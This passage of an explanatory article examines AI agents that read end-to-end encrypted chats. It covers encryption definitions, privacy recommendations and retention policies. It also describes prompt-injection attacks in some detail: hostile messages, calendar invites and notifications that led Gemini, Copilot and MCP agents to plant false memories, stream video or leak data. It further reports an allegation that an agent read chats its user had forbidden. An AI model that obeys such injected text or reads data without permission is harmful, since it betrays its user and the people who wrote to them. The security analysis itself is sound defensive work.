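WhatsApp introduced its server-made summaries after the paper appeared. Under these rules, they would move WhatsApp from category 2 to category 3, even though they are off by default and run in trusted hardware. The paper does not accept such hardware as a substitute for E2EE. Users who leave the feature off can't tell whether others in the chat have turned it on, which is a reason for the move even though WhatsApp treats those users the same as before.

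The stricter standard also reflects a benefit that encryption has only when nearly everyone uses it. If a messenger attracts mainly supporters of one political movement, having it on a phone reveals something about the owner, however good the encryption is. Having WhatsApp or iMessage reveals almost nothing, because a journalist's source uses the same app as a family arranging dinner. Knodel and colleagues argue that an app made only for secret conversations could not offer this protection.

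AI features could turn full encryption into a setting that only cautious people choose, and the choice itself would then single them out. The paper supports this with a hypothetical example and earlier work on privacy tools such as Tor, but it does not measure what AI features have done so far. The risk also depends on who can see the setting. If Bob turns off an agent on his own phone, his choice may be visible only to the company that makes the agent.

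The paper ends with four recommendations:

- **Training:** Developers should not use E2EE content to train shared models, meaning models that people outside the conversation can use.
- **Processing:** AI features should process messages on the user's own device where possible. If the processing happens elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the content should serve only that user's requests.
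- **Disclosure:** A messaging company should not claim to provide E2EE without qualification if, by default, a third party uses the content of any conversation.
- **Consent:** AI features should generally be off until the user turns them on.

The processing rule is very hard for servers to meet. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on text without decrypting it, could satisfy the rule, but in 2025 it was far too slow for a large language model.

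### Four agents on Bob's phone

The two sides often have different agents in mind. The table shows whether their main premises hold for four agents: one that summarises Alice's messages entirely on Bob's phone, one that sends them to a company's server to be summarised, one that was switched on by default, and one that reads the chat although Bob has forbidden it.

| Premise | Local summary | Server summary | On by default | Forbidden by Bob |
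|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cipher is intact | True | True | True | True |
| The text stays on an endpoint Bob can trust | True | False | True only if the model runs on the phone | False |
| Bob chose the reader | True if he asked for the summary | True if he asked and knew where the text would go | Doubtful | False |
| The messaging app has lost control of the text | True if the operating system makes the summary, false if the app does | Same as for a local summary | True if the agent is outside the app | True |

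The cipher is intact for every agent in the table, so that fact can't help anyone decide which agents are acceptable.

**The local summary** is the strongest case for saying that nothing is broken. Alice's words stay on a device that already had them, and Knodel and colleagues consider such processing fully compatible with E2EE. Whittaker's objection about control still applies if the operating system makes the summary, because a copy might remain after Signal has deleted the message. But the Knodel paper's definition of local processing excludes a private container in the cloud, even one reserved for a single user, so the virtual machine that Meta gives each Muse user does not qualify.

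A local summary can still cause harm if it is wrong. Knodel and colleagues imagine a group chat in which Eve tricks the AI feature on Alice's phone into misrepresenting what Bob wrote. Bob's message arrives intact, but Alice may act on the false summary. The researchers leave open whether this violates integrity, the guarantee against undetected tampering. Unlike a disclosure to a third party, which cannot be undone, a false summary can be checked against the original message.

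When a server writes the summary, the text goes beyond the endpoints. The server belongs to neither Alice nor Bob, and a hacker or a court can now try to get the text from the company that runs it. Anyone who still thinks that nothing is broken has to argue that Bob chose this, and Bob may not know what he is choosing. In early 2025 Apple had not published how Apple Intelligence decided which requests to send to its servers, so one request for a summary could be fully compatible with E2EE and the next one not. Whittaker's point about independent developers applies to Siri AI reading Signal, but not to WhatsApp's own summaries, which WhatsApp chose to offer.

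The comparison with a secretary is weaker when the agent is on by default, because Bob never chose to use it. Apple first released Apple Intelligence switched off, then turned it on by default in iOS 18.3. Samsung shipped the phones it launched in January 2025 with Galaxy AI switched on. If such a feature works entirely on the phone, the messages remain confidential and the objection is about consent. If it uses a server, one decision by a manufacturer can expose conversations on millions of phones, including messages from people who turned the feature off on their own phones. CircleID points out that the sender has no way to know this is happening.

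**If Bob has forbidden the agent** to read his messages and it does so anyway, its access can't be defended as his choice. AppleInsider accused Muse of doing this on the Mac, but the evidence is thin. Such an agent would be acting like spyware, which also leaves the cipher intact even though the phone is no longer private. E2EE has always depended on the device being secure, and that doesn't excuse software that makes the device insecure.

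### Whom does the agent work for?

Green welcomed the paper when its first version appeared but said he did not agree with all its conclusions, without listing the ones he rejected. He uses the term E2EE more narrowly than Knodel and colleagues, who hold that an app that routinely uploads plaintext no longer offers E2EE in the full sense. Green would say that a phone can deliver a message with E2EE and then upload the text to a server that can read it, and that the narrow technical guarantee would still hold.

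Green does not think this excuses the company. Apple, for example, tells customers that it can't decrypt their iMessages. If an iPhone delivered a message securely and then sent its text to another Apple server that could read it, Apple would have kept the technical guarantee but arguably broken its promise. He also considers a WhatsApp group in which one member turns on a service that uploads everyone's messages to WhatsApp, and asks whether the encryption notice at the top of the chat would still be accurate for the others.

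Green is also less reassured by local processing. A capable agent on Bob's phone could answer questions about everything Bob has written and received. Green worries that governments will want to question it too, for example about whether the owner has written anything that might be hate speech or has cheated on their taxes. If they could, where the model runs would matter less than who may question it. When Green wrote, politicians in Britain and the European Union were debating laws that would require companies to scan private messages. Officials could argue that such questions respect privacy, because no police officer would read the messages and the agent would report only suspected crimes.

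Under the paper's definitions, that report would breach E2EE because it would give a third party a derivative of Bob's messages. But the local agent would have met those definitions on the day Bob installed it. Green argues that someone could later repurpose an acceptable agent without moving it off the phone. Knodel and colleagues similarly warn that any route giving assistants access to messages for good purposes could also be used to track and target people. Both are predictions about what governments and companies might do, and neither Green nor the paper describes a government that had questioned people's agents in this way.

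### Confidentiality and security from person to person

Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for two kinds of protection. In the formal definition of cryptographic confidentiality, the attacker *A* has the ciphertext *c* and the length *ℓ* of the message. Suppose instead that *A* has *v*, which stands for everything an outsider obtains from the conversation by any route. It includes the ciphertext and its length, but also any uploaded screenshot, any summary in a company's logs and the remark about nuts on the restaurant's booking form. The condition becomes:

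$$\Pr[A(v)=f(m)] \le \Pr[A'(\ell)=f(m)] + \varepsilon$$

This is a strict form of person-to-person security. A summary that never leaves Bob's phone satisfies both conditions. If an ordinary server makes the summary, the original condition still holds because the ciphertext is as hard to read as before, but the new one fails because *v* now contains the message itself.

The new condition also fails if Bob tells a friend what Alice wrote, even though his phone isn't at fault. The difference between his gossip and an agent's upload depends on whether Bob knew what he was sharing and meant to share it, which can't be determined mathematically.

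Signal can provide cryptographic confidentiality with its own code, which it publishes so that outsiders can check it. Security from person to person also depends on Apple or Google, on the maker of any agent Bob installs, and on Bob. Alice can compare security codes with him to check that nobody has swapped their keys. But she would have to ask him whether an agent is reading the chat on his phone, and he may not know.

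## What can a hostile incoming message make an agent do?

Suppose Mallory, cryptographers' usual name for an active attacker, has Bob's phone number and sends him a message on WhatsApp or Signal. Without an agent, nothing happens until Bob reads the message and decides what to do. If an agent reads his chats, Mallory's message enters the same context window as Bob's own requests, and the agent may act on it.

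### Why an inbox is so exposed

Early warnings about prompt injection often concerned the web. Nolan describes malicious websites that hide instructions for AI browsers. Those attacks work only if an agent visits the site, whereas Mallory can message a chosen victim directly, at a chosen time, and try again with little effort. Some apps hold back a stranger's first message until the user accepts it, but this offers little protection if Mallory is in a group with Bob or has taken over a friend's account.

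Encryption doesn't stop a hostile message, which passes the app's authentication and integrity checks because Mallory did send it and it arrived intact. Encryption also prevents the server from scanning messages for known attacks, as an email provider can, because the server carries only ciphertext. Any screening has to happen after decryption, on Bob's phone or at the company that runs the agent.

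### How a message turns into an instruction

The program around the model can label parts of the context window, marking one as Bob's request and another as content from a chat, and developers train models to give Bob's request priority. But the model processes the labels and the chat content together, and nothing in the program enforces the priority, which is only a tendency the model learned in training. If Mallory's message looks enough like a request, the model may generate a tool call that carries it out.

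Prompt injection therefore differs from phishing, which has to fool Bob himself. It also differs from malware because Mallory sends only words, so the phone's security software has no hostile program to detect. The agent uses only tools that Bob has allowed.

Whether a hostile message works depends partly on chance. Models usually sample from several likely continuations, so a message that fails once might work on another try. Researchers therefore report how often attacks succeed, and seldom call a model simply safe or unsafe.

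### What Mallory needs, and what could go wrong

Mallory needs a way to reach Bob and a rough idea of which assistant he uses, but not his password, his encryption keys, or a malicious app on his phone.

Bob may have to do something before an attack works, such as ask the agent to read out his new messages. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to do anything. They used the term for EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that an attacker could exploit by email. An agent that checks messages unprompted also gives Mallory an opportunity for a zero-click attack. Muse seems to have checked messages unprompted when it reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal.

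The possible harm depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. Each row of the table adds a power to those above it.

| What Bob's agent may do | What a hostile message could cause |
|---|---|
| Read new messages and answer Bob | A false summary, or words that Alice never wrote reported as hers |
| Keep a memory | A false note that affects answers long after Bob has deleted the message |
| Read older chats and files | Private material from other conversations pulled into the context window |
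| Send messages or open links | Alice's messages passed to Mallory, or messages to Alice in Bob's name |
| Control other apps, the home or payments | A video call, an open window or a purchase that Bob didn't want |

The action in the first row can do more damage than it seems to. If a hostile message makes the agent falsely tell Bob that Alice has moved dinner to another address, Bob will probably go there.

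### Calendar invitations and Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) tested Google's Gemini assistant, which can read a user's calendar and email. A stranger can put text into a calendar by sending an invitation, just as they can put text into an inbox by sending an email. The researchers used such invitations to make Gemini open a victim's internet-connected windows and stream video of the victim through Zoom.

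The researchers wanted to dispel the belief that attacks on commercial AI products require inside access, expensive hardware or expertise in machine learning. Their attacker only had to send an invitation or an email with simple text in the subject line. They also believed that by early 2025 AI applications were more vulnerable to such attacks than to traditional attacks that corrupt a computer's memory. The demonstrations support the first point well, but tests of one assistant can't establish the second, which is a judgement about the whole industry.

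The researchers shared their findings with Google, which strengthened Gemini's defences. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Google stopped injected text from triggering a chain of tools or planting an instruction that would take effect later in the conversation.

### The WhatsApp connector

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) tested an agent that reached WhatsApp through a connector using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. The WhatsApp connector was trustworthy, but the agent also had a second connector from an attacker. The second connector extracted the user's WhatsApp messages through the first.

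*WhatsApp MCP exploited* (pratikdhanave, 2025) describes another version in which the attacker needed no connector and had only to send the victim an ordinary WhatsApp message. This version is more worrying for most people, who can avoid installing a suspicious tool but can't easily stop strangers from writing to them. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", called the WhatsApp demonstration "even more concerning" than an example in which a malicious tool stole a private file.

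The attack did not break WhatsApp's encryption. Invariant Labs offers a scanner that checks MCP connectors for security problems. It may catch a malicious connector before anyone uses it, but a hostile message arrives later, through a connector that is not itself malicious.

### Notifications and Gemini's voice assistant

The best-documented messaging case in research published in 2026 also involved Gemini. Security researcher Or Yair of SafeBreach tested whether Google's new defences would work if the hostile text came from a chat. He used the voice assistant on Android phones, where a feature called Utilities reads notifications aloud. He reported a flaw on 17 August 2025, about six weeks after Google's change to Gemini and WhatsApp took effect.

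Any app that could put a notification on the phone could carry the attack, including WhatsApp, Signal and ordinary text messages. The victim had to ask Gemini to read the notifications, which people often do while driving. Yair then obtained results at nearly every level of permission:

- **Speech:** Gemini reported a message that a real contact had never sent. The attacker didn't need to know the contact's name in advance.
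- **Memory:** Gemini saved a false name for the user. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so the false entry could follow them to a tablet or a smart speaker.
- **Schedules:** Gemini created a task to read the user's recent messages every evening at eight.
- **Apps and devices:** Gemini opened connected windows, and made the phone join a Zoom meeting and stream live video.

Some of these actions required the user's consent, and Yair found a way to make a harmless reply count as consent to something else. The victim had to reply, but didn't know what they were agreeing to. Once the scheduled task exists, Gemini reads new messages every day without being asked, so a later attack would need less from the victim than the first one did.

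SafeBreach did not show anyone's chat history leaving the phone. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) lists "data exfiltration" as a potential result, which is a reasonable fear, but the published demonstrations did not show it.

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that it had stopped the reported attacks by improving its content classifier, software that screens text for attacks. SafeBreach published its account in June 2026. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the fix on its own servers and that the researchers found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. The Hacker News (2026) notes that SafeBreach lists no CVE, the catalogue number security teams use to track known flaws.

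The case therefore doesn't show how Gemini would respond to the same messages today. It is still a reason to be cautious about the fix, because Google had already defended Gemini against the calendar attacks when one researcher restored almost all of their effects by using a different source of text. The classifier is a better filter, but Gemini still receives strangers' messages and its owner's requests together.

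Criminals have begun to try prompt injection on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This shows that attackers have a motive, and phone agents are starting to be able to make payments. But it isn't evidence of similar attacks through private chats.

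### Why Britain's cybersecurity agency expects no complete fix

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection. A website may insert a visitor's search text into a database command written in SQL, and an attacker can type text that the database runs as part of that command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Many websites have still been breached through SQL injection, but only because someone didn't take this precaution.

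By December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had concluded that prompt injection might be worse than SQL injection, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). The agency had earlier thought it might become the "SQL injection of the future". The remedies for SQL injection and several other old flaws work by separating instructions from data, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains in remarks quoted in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025). His paper *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that current language models enforce no such security boundary inside a prompt.

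TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC wants developers to treat models as "confusable deputies". "Confused deputy" is an old term for a program that has powers an outsider lacks and can be tricked into using them for that outsider. Bob's agent fits this description because it can open Bob's chats and Mallory can't. The NCSC advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what a deceived model can do. Several newer agent designs aim to set such limits.

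This argument is about what anyone can guarantee. It doesn't set a minimum for how often attacks succeed, and their success rate has fallen substantially.

### Injection rates in 2026

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and many also put filters around the model. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, which publishes test results for each of its Claude models in a document called a system card.

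The security firm Gray Swan developed Anthropic's main 2026 benchmark for attacks on agents, working with Anthropic and with British and American government institutes. According to TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a screen, and it draws on 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older benchmark on which attacks against Claude models had almost stopped working. The Decoder reports a separate test of browser agents, and Digital Applied (2026) gives results for coding agents against attacks that adapt to the model.

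| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% on one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.8% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.6% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
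| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding agent, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding agent, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

The fall from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 took about two months, and it is good evidence of progress because both models were tested on the same benchmark. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model designed for quick and repetitive work, is also much better than its predecessor at ignoring hidden commands, according to Pogorelec (2026). That could matter for messaging, where an assistant may have to read hundreds of messages a day at low cost.

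A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the next. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticized the card for giving this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Both findings can be right, since a model may improve against one set of attacks and get worse against another.

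The filters around a model can also greatly reduce hijacking. VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of 31 percent for an Anthropic browser agent before its safeguards engaged. A company that builds an assistant on the same model without those safeguards cannot assume it will match the published rate of zero.

The safety of Bob's phone is harder to judge. The main benchmark covers coding, tool use and screen control, and none of the tests in the table was designed around a private inbox. The results for Claude also don't apply to Gemini, Siri AI or Muse. VentureBeat found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish results from different injection tests, so their numbers can't be compared directly. In November 2025, Gray Swan's tests showed attack success rates as high as 92 percent against rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but newer models have since replaced both.

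OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the NCSC holds the same view. Progress since then doesn't refute this. An attack success rate of 0.2 percent is low enough to make many attacks unprofitable, but a person whose safety depends on secret messages may need stronger protection.

### A hundred attempts

Mallory can write to Bob more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

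$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The term in brackets is the chance that a single attempt fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Mallory therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An older test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows the size of the difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached about 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. (That the last figure matches the example above is a coincidence.)

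One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one agent in ten falls for 10 percent of attempts and the other nine never do. The average success rate is still 1 percent per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each agent, Mallory has almost certainly deceived the vulnerable one and none of the rest. The overall success rate is then about 10 percent instead of 63 percent. Sending Bob the same failed message again may be nearly useless.

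A skilled attacker can also do better than the formula predicts. If the agent sends replies, Mallory can use them to learn which messages come closest to working and adjust the next one. Mallory could also practise on a copy of the same assistant before writing to Bob, so the first message he receives may be the hundredth attempt. But Bob may block a stranger who keeps sending odd messages, and the company may notice the pattern and update its filter.

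Mallory can also send one message each to a million people. At a 0.2 percent success rate, the attack would work on about 2,000 of them on average. But if they all use the same assistant, the outcomes will tend to be correlated. A message may fail on almost every phone, or it may exploit a weakness and work on a large share of them until the company fixes the weakness.

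## How does private content leave the device once an agent has read it?

Mallory learns nothing by sending a hostile message unless Bob's agent sends something back. But Alice's words can also leave Bob's phone without an attack. A cloud assistant sends them to the company that runs it as part of its normal work, and an agent may pass them to the wrong person.

### Three conditions for theft

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker can steal data through an agent if it can read private data, such as Bob's chats, takes in untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written), and can send information out.

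To steal Alice's messages, Mallory needs an agent that can open Bob's chats, reads Mallory's text, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft. An agent that can't open the chats has no messages to steal, and one that never reads Mallory's text can't take instructions from it. If the agent can't send anything out, Mallory may still trick it into collecting Alice's messages but never receives them.

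A messaging agent meets the first two conditions as soon as Bob connects it, because Alice's private messages and Mallory's hostile one arrive in the same app. Usually, the only condition that can still be removed is a route for sending the data out. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products that had this weakness between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Grok, and says the vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking that route.

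It is hard to block every route by which private content can leave the device. A web search, an image that loads from another site or a link that Bob taps can all carry information to someone else. The agent that books Bob's dinner has to send some information to search for restaurants and fill in a form. Combining connectors from several companies adds another problem, because no single vendor controls what the combination can do.

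Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three abilities. The best models now resist most attempts, so "easily" is too strong for them. But his advice to avoid the combination doesn't depend on how often a model is fooled.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers that can search their email, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found that an outsider could use it to steal a company's internal data by sending an employee one email.

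The email became part of the material that Copilot searches. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer then caused the employee's software to send a request that carried internal information to the attacker's server. The employee had only used Copilot normally and saw no sign of a leak.

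*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot as the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from an AI product in real use. Willison lists earlier cases, so the attack was new mainly because the victim didn't have to click anything. To prevent such attacks, Microsoft had screened incoming text for hidden instructions, removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and restricted which addresses the software could contact. Researchers got past all three defences.

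Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May, and finished the fix on its own servers that month. Aim cofounder Adir Gruss said five months was a very long time for such a repair (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He thought it took that long partly because Microsoft's teams had to learn about a new kind of flaw.

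Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, and nobody is known to have used the flaw outside research. The evidence for this comes mainly from Microsoft, since Copilot runs on its servers. EchoLeak involved office data, which is not normally end-to-end encrypted, but an agent with access to decrypted chats could leak them in the same way.

Researchers soon found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no sign of a campaign against real users. The Next Web (2026) reported that in June 2026 Copilot had another such flaw, SearchLeak, which could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft had closed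 the route EchoLeak used to send data out, but other routes remained.

### What the company keeps

How long a company keeps messages sent to its cloud model depends on the assistant. The terms below are for personal accounts and come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, and support pages from Microsoft and Apple.

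| Assistant | Normal storage | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours if the user turns activity off; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for temporary chats; longer if security or the law requires it |
| Claude | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat |
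| Microsoft Copilot | 18 months, unless the user deletes the history sooner | None given |
| Siri, terms of February 2026 | Transcripts for up to 2 years, not linked to the user's Apple account | Longer for a small share that Apple reviews |
| Apple Intelligence on Apple's servers | Not stored after the answer | None given |

The last row also covers requests that the new Siri AI sends to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running models on protected servers. Apple (2026) says nobody, including Apple, can access the data there.

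Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Bob can follow this advice when he types, but an agent that fetches his messages with Alice enters her words for him. Google disconnects a Gemini chat from the user's account before outside reviewers see it. That hides Bob's account, but reviewers can still read about Alice and her clinic if the text mentions them.

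Turning activity off stops Google from training on Bob's future chats unless he sends feedback. If he reports a bad answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of his chats, including content from connected apps, and may keep what it reviews for up to three years. Even if Bob turned activity off to protect his friends, reporting an answer that had nothing to do with them could undo that protection.

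Businesses can often negotiate stricter terms, including "zero data retention". In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations with such terms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text, and the system logs every approved review. This is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but a company that builds a messaging assistant on one of these models can't promise its users that no copy of their messages will be kept.

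### What Siri sent to Apple

Users can't always tell from a company's terms which requests reach its servers. In *AppleStorm*, a study for the security firm Lumia, Magid (2025) recorded what Siri sent from a Mac. When he asked Siri to send a WhatsApp message, the text and the recipient's phone number also went to Apple's ordinary Siri servers, which are not part of Private Cloud Compute.

Turning off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp made no difference. Magid then blocked Siri's connection to Apple, and the WhatsApp message still went through. This result matters most because it shows that Apple didn't need the copy to deliver the message. The finding covers only messages that people send through Siri, and Magid did not find that Siri uploaded the rest of their WhatsApp chats.

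Lumia reported the problem to Apple in February 2025. Apple acknowledged it in March and said it would work on a fix, but in July it said the cause was the way other companies' apps used SiriKit, its system for connecting apps to Siri. Magid doubted this because he saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage and with a test app he had built from Apple's instructions. Apple said it "respectfully disagrees" with the research and pointed to its privacy policies, according to CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling* (2025).

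Apple's policy discloses that Siri may send requests to its servers, but a WhatsApp user who dictates "Good morning" to a friend has little reason to expect that Apple will get a copy. Apple has since rebuilt Siri, so the test doesn't show what Siri AI sends today.

Incoming messages may be treated differently from outgoing ones. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Apple says Siri reads unread messages aloud without sending their contents to Apple's servers. EFF found no equivalent statement from Google about the notifications that Gemini's Utilities feature reads. When EFF asked, Google gave only a general answer about protecting data.

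### Memory and disappearing messages

An agent's copies of a disappearing message, like Recall's screenshots, remain after the message is gone. If Alice sent Bob a message set to disappear after an hour and Gemini saved it in Bob's Gemini activity, that copy could last 18 months under the default setting.

Google says that deleting data in a connected app doesn't delete it from Gemini's activity. OpenAI says that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access but leaves the conversations that already used its data. Bob has to find and delete those conversations himself. Alice can't delete them, and probably doesn't know they exist.

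An agent's memory can keep information from a message without keeping the message itself. A note that "Alice can't eat nuts" has no link to the message it came from, so deleting the message doesn't delete the note. Gemini's memory feature may also use sensitive details from past chats to personalise later answers. Training can make a disclosure last even longer. If Bob has let Anthropic train on his chats and later changes his mind, the company stops using them for future training but can't remove them from models it has already trained.

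An agent can keep a conversation even if Alice and Bob both want it to disappear. To follow Alice's deletion timer, the agent would have to receive the timer with the message and apply it to every copy and note, including those on the company's servers.

### Whisper Leak

Traffic between Bob's phone and a cloud model is encrypted, but an eavesdropper can still see its size and timing. These reveal more than the length of an ordinary chat message does, because chatbots usually send an answer in many small pieces as the model writes it. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals what the user asked about.

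The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, wording the question 100 different ways, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the traffic alone. For most of the models, the software separated the two groups almost perfectly.

An eavesdropper would have to find a rare topic in a huge amount of traffic, such as 100 conversations about money laundering among a million others. For 17 of the models, the researchers projected that an eavesdropper could find between 5 and 20 of the 100 without any false alarms. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, finding 5 would have produced about 450 false alarms.

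The projection of no false alarms is weakly supported. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 could easily go unnoticed among 11,716 questions, yet it would produce about 100 false alarms in a million conversations. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these figures. They tested typed questions, and a summary of a group chat might be easier or harder to recognise.

Microsoft (2025) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections by November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer to disguise its size. In a test of one model, the added text lowered the software's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, where 100 would be perfect. Microsoft considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit, though none of the defences the researchers tried removed it completely. A model that runs on Bob's phone avoids the problem because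 it sends no such traffic.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Suppose Bob's manager, Carol, asks why he is leaving early on Thursday, and Bob tells his agent to answer her. The agent writes, "Bob is meeting Alice after her clinic appointment." The answer is accurate and explains why he is leaving, but Alice told Bob about the clinic and did not tell Carol.

A messaging app encrypts each message for particular recipients. Once the text is in an agent's context window, that restriction no longer applies unless the developer has built in a replacement. Bob's agent has to judge from the conversation what Alice would want Carol to know. It could also choose the wrong Alice from Bob's contacts, or quote a private chat in a group. An agent with private data and a way to send it could make these mistakes even if it ignored every hostile instruction.

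The agent can also disclose private content without sending a message. If it adds "Dinner with Alice, after her clinic appointment" to a calendar that Bob shares with his team, the team can read it. Google warns that changes Gemini makes to shared content may be visible to everyone with access. Google also says that Gemini Agent, a feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser, may share information from a chat, including content from connected apps, with the websites it uses.

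Google tells people who let Gemini operate their Android apps that it "can make mistakes" and that they are responsible for what it does. Google advises them to supervise Gemini closely and not to use it for tasks involving sensitive information. Bob can check one reply to Carol before it goes out, but if the agent answers dozens of messages a day, he would have to read each draft and remember who told him what, which is much of the work he wanted the agent to do.

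## What legal protection do messages lose when an agent reads them?

If a court orders Signal or WhatsApp to hand over Alice's messages to Bob, the company has no readable text to give, only account details and whatever metadata it keeps. But if Bob's agent has sent those messages to a company that keeps transcripts, a court can order that company to produce them.

Something similar happened with location data. Google used to store detailed location histories for hundreds of millions of phones. In 2016 it received its first warrant for data on every phone near a crime scene, and in 2020 it received more than 11,000. In July 2025 Google moved the records to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. These figures appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a major ruling on data that people leave with technology companies.

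Police have begun to ask for AI chats too. According to Best Lawyers, the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's ChatGPT history became public in Maine in the fall of 2025, in a dark web investigation. Police can also find chats on a user's device. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a case in which a suspect gave police a passcode and permission to search, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

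### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search something a person reasonably expects to be private. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned cheques and deposit slips held by a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which concerned the numbers a man had dialled on his landline. Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave Bob without constitutional protection for anything his agent uploads.

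The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned a week of location records held by a phone company. The Court reasoned that the records revealed far more than a bank slip does, and that people did not really "share" them because taking part in modern life requires a phone.

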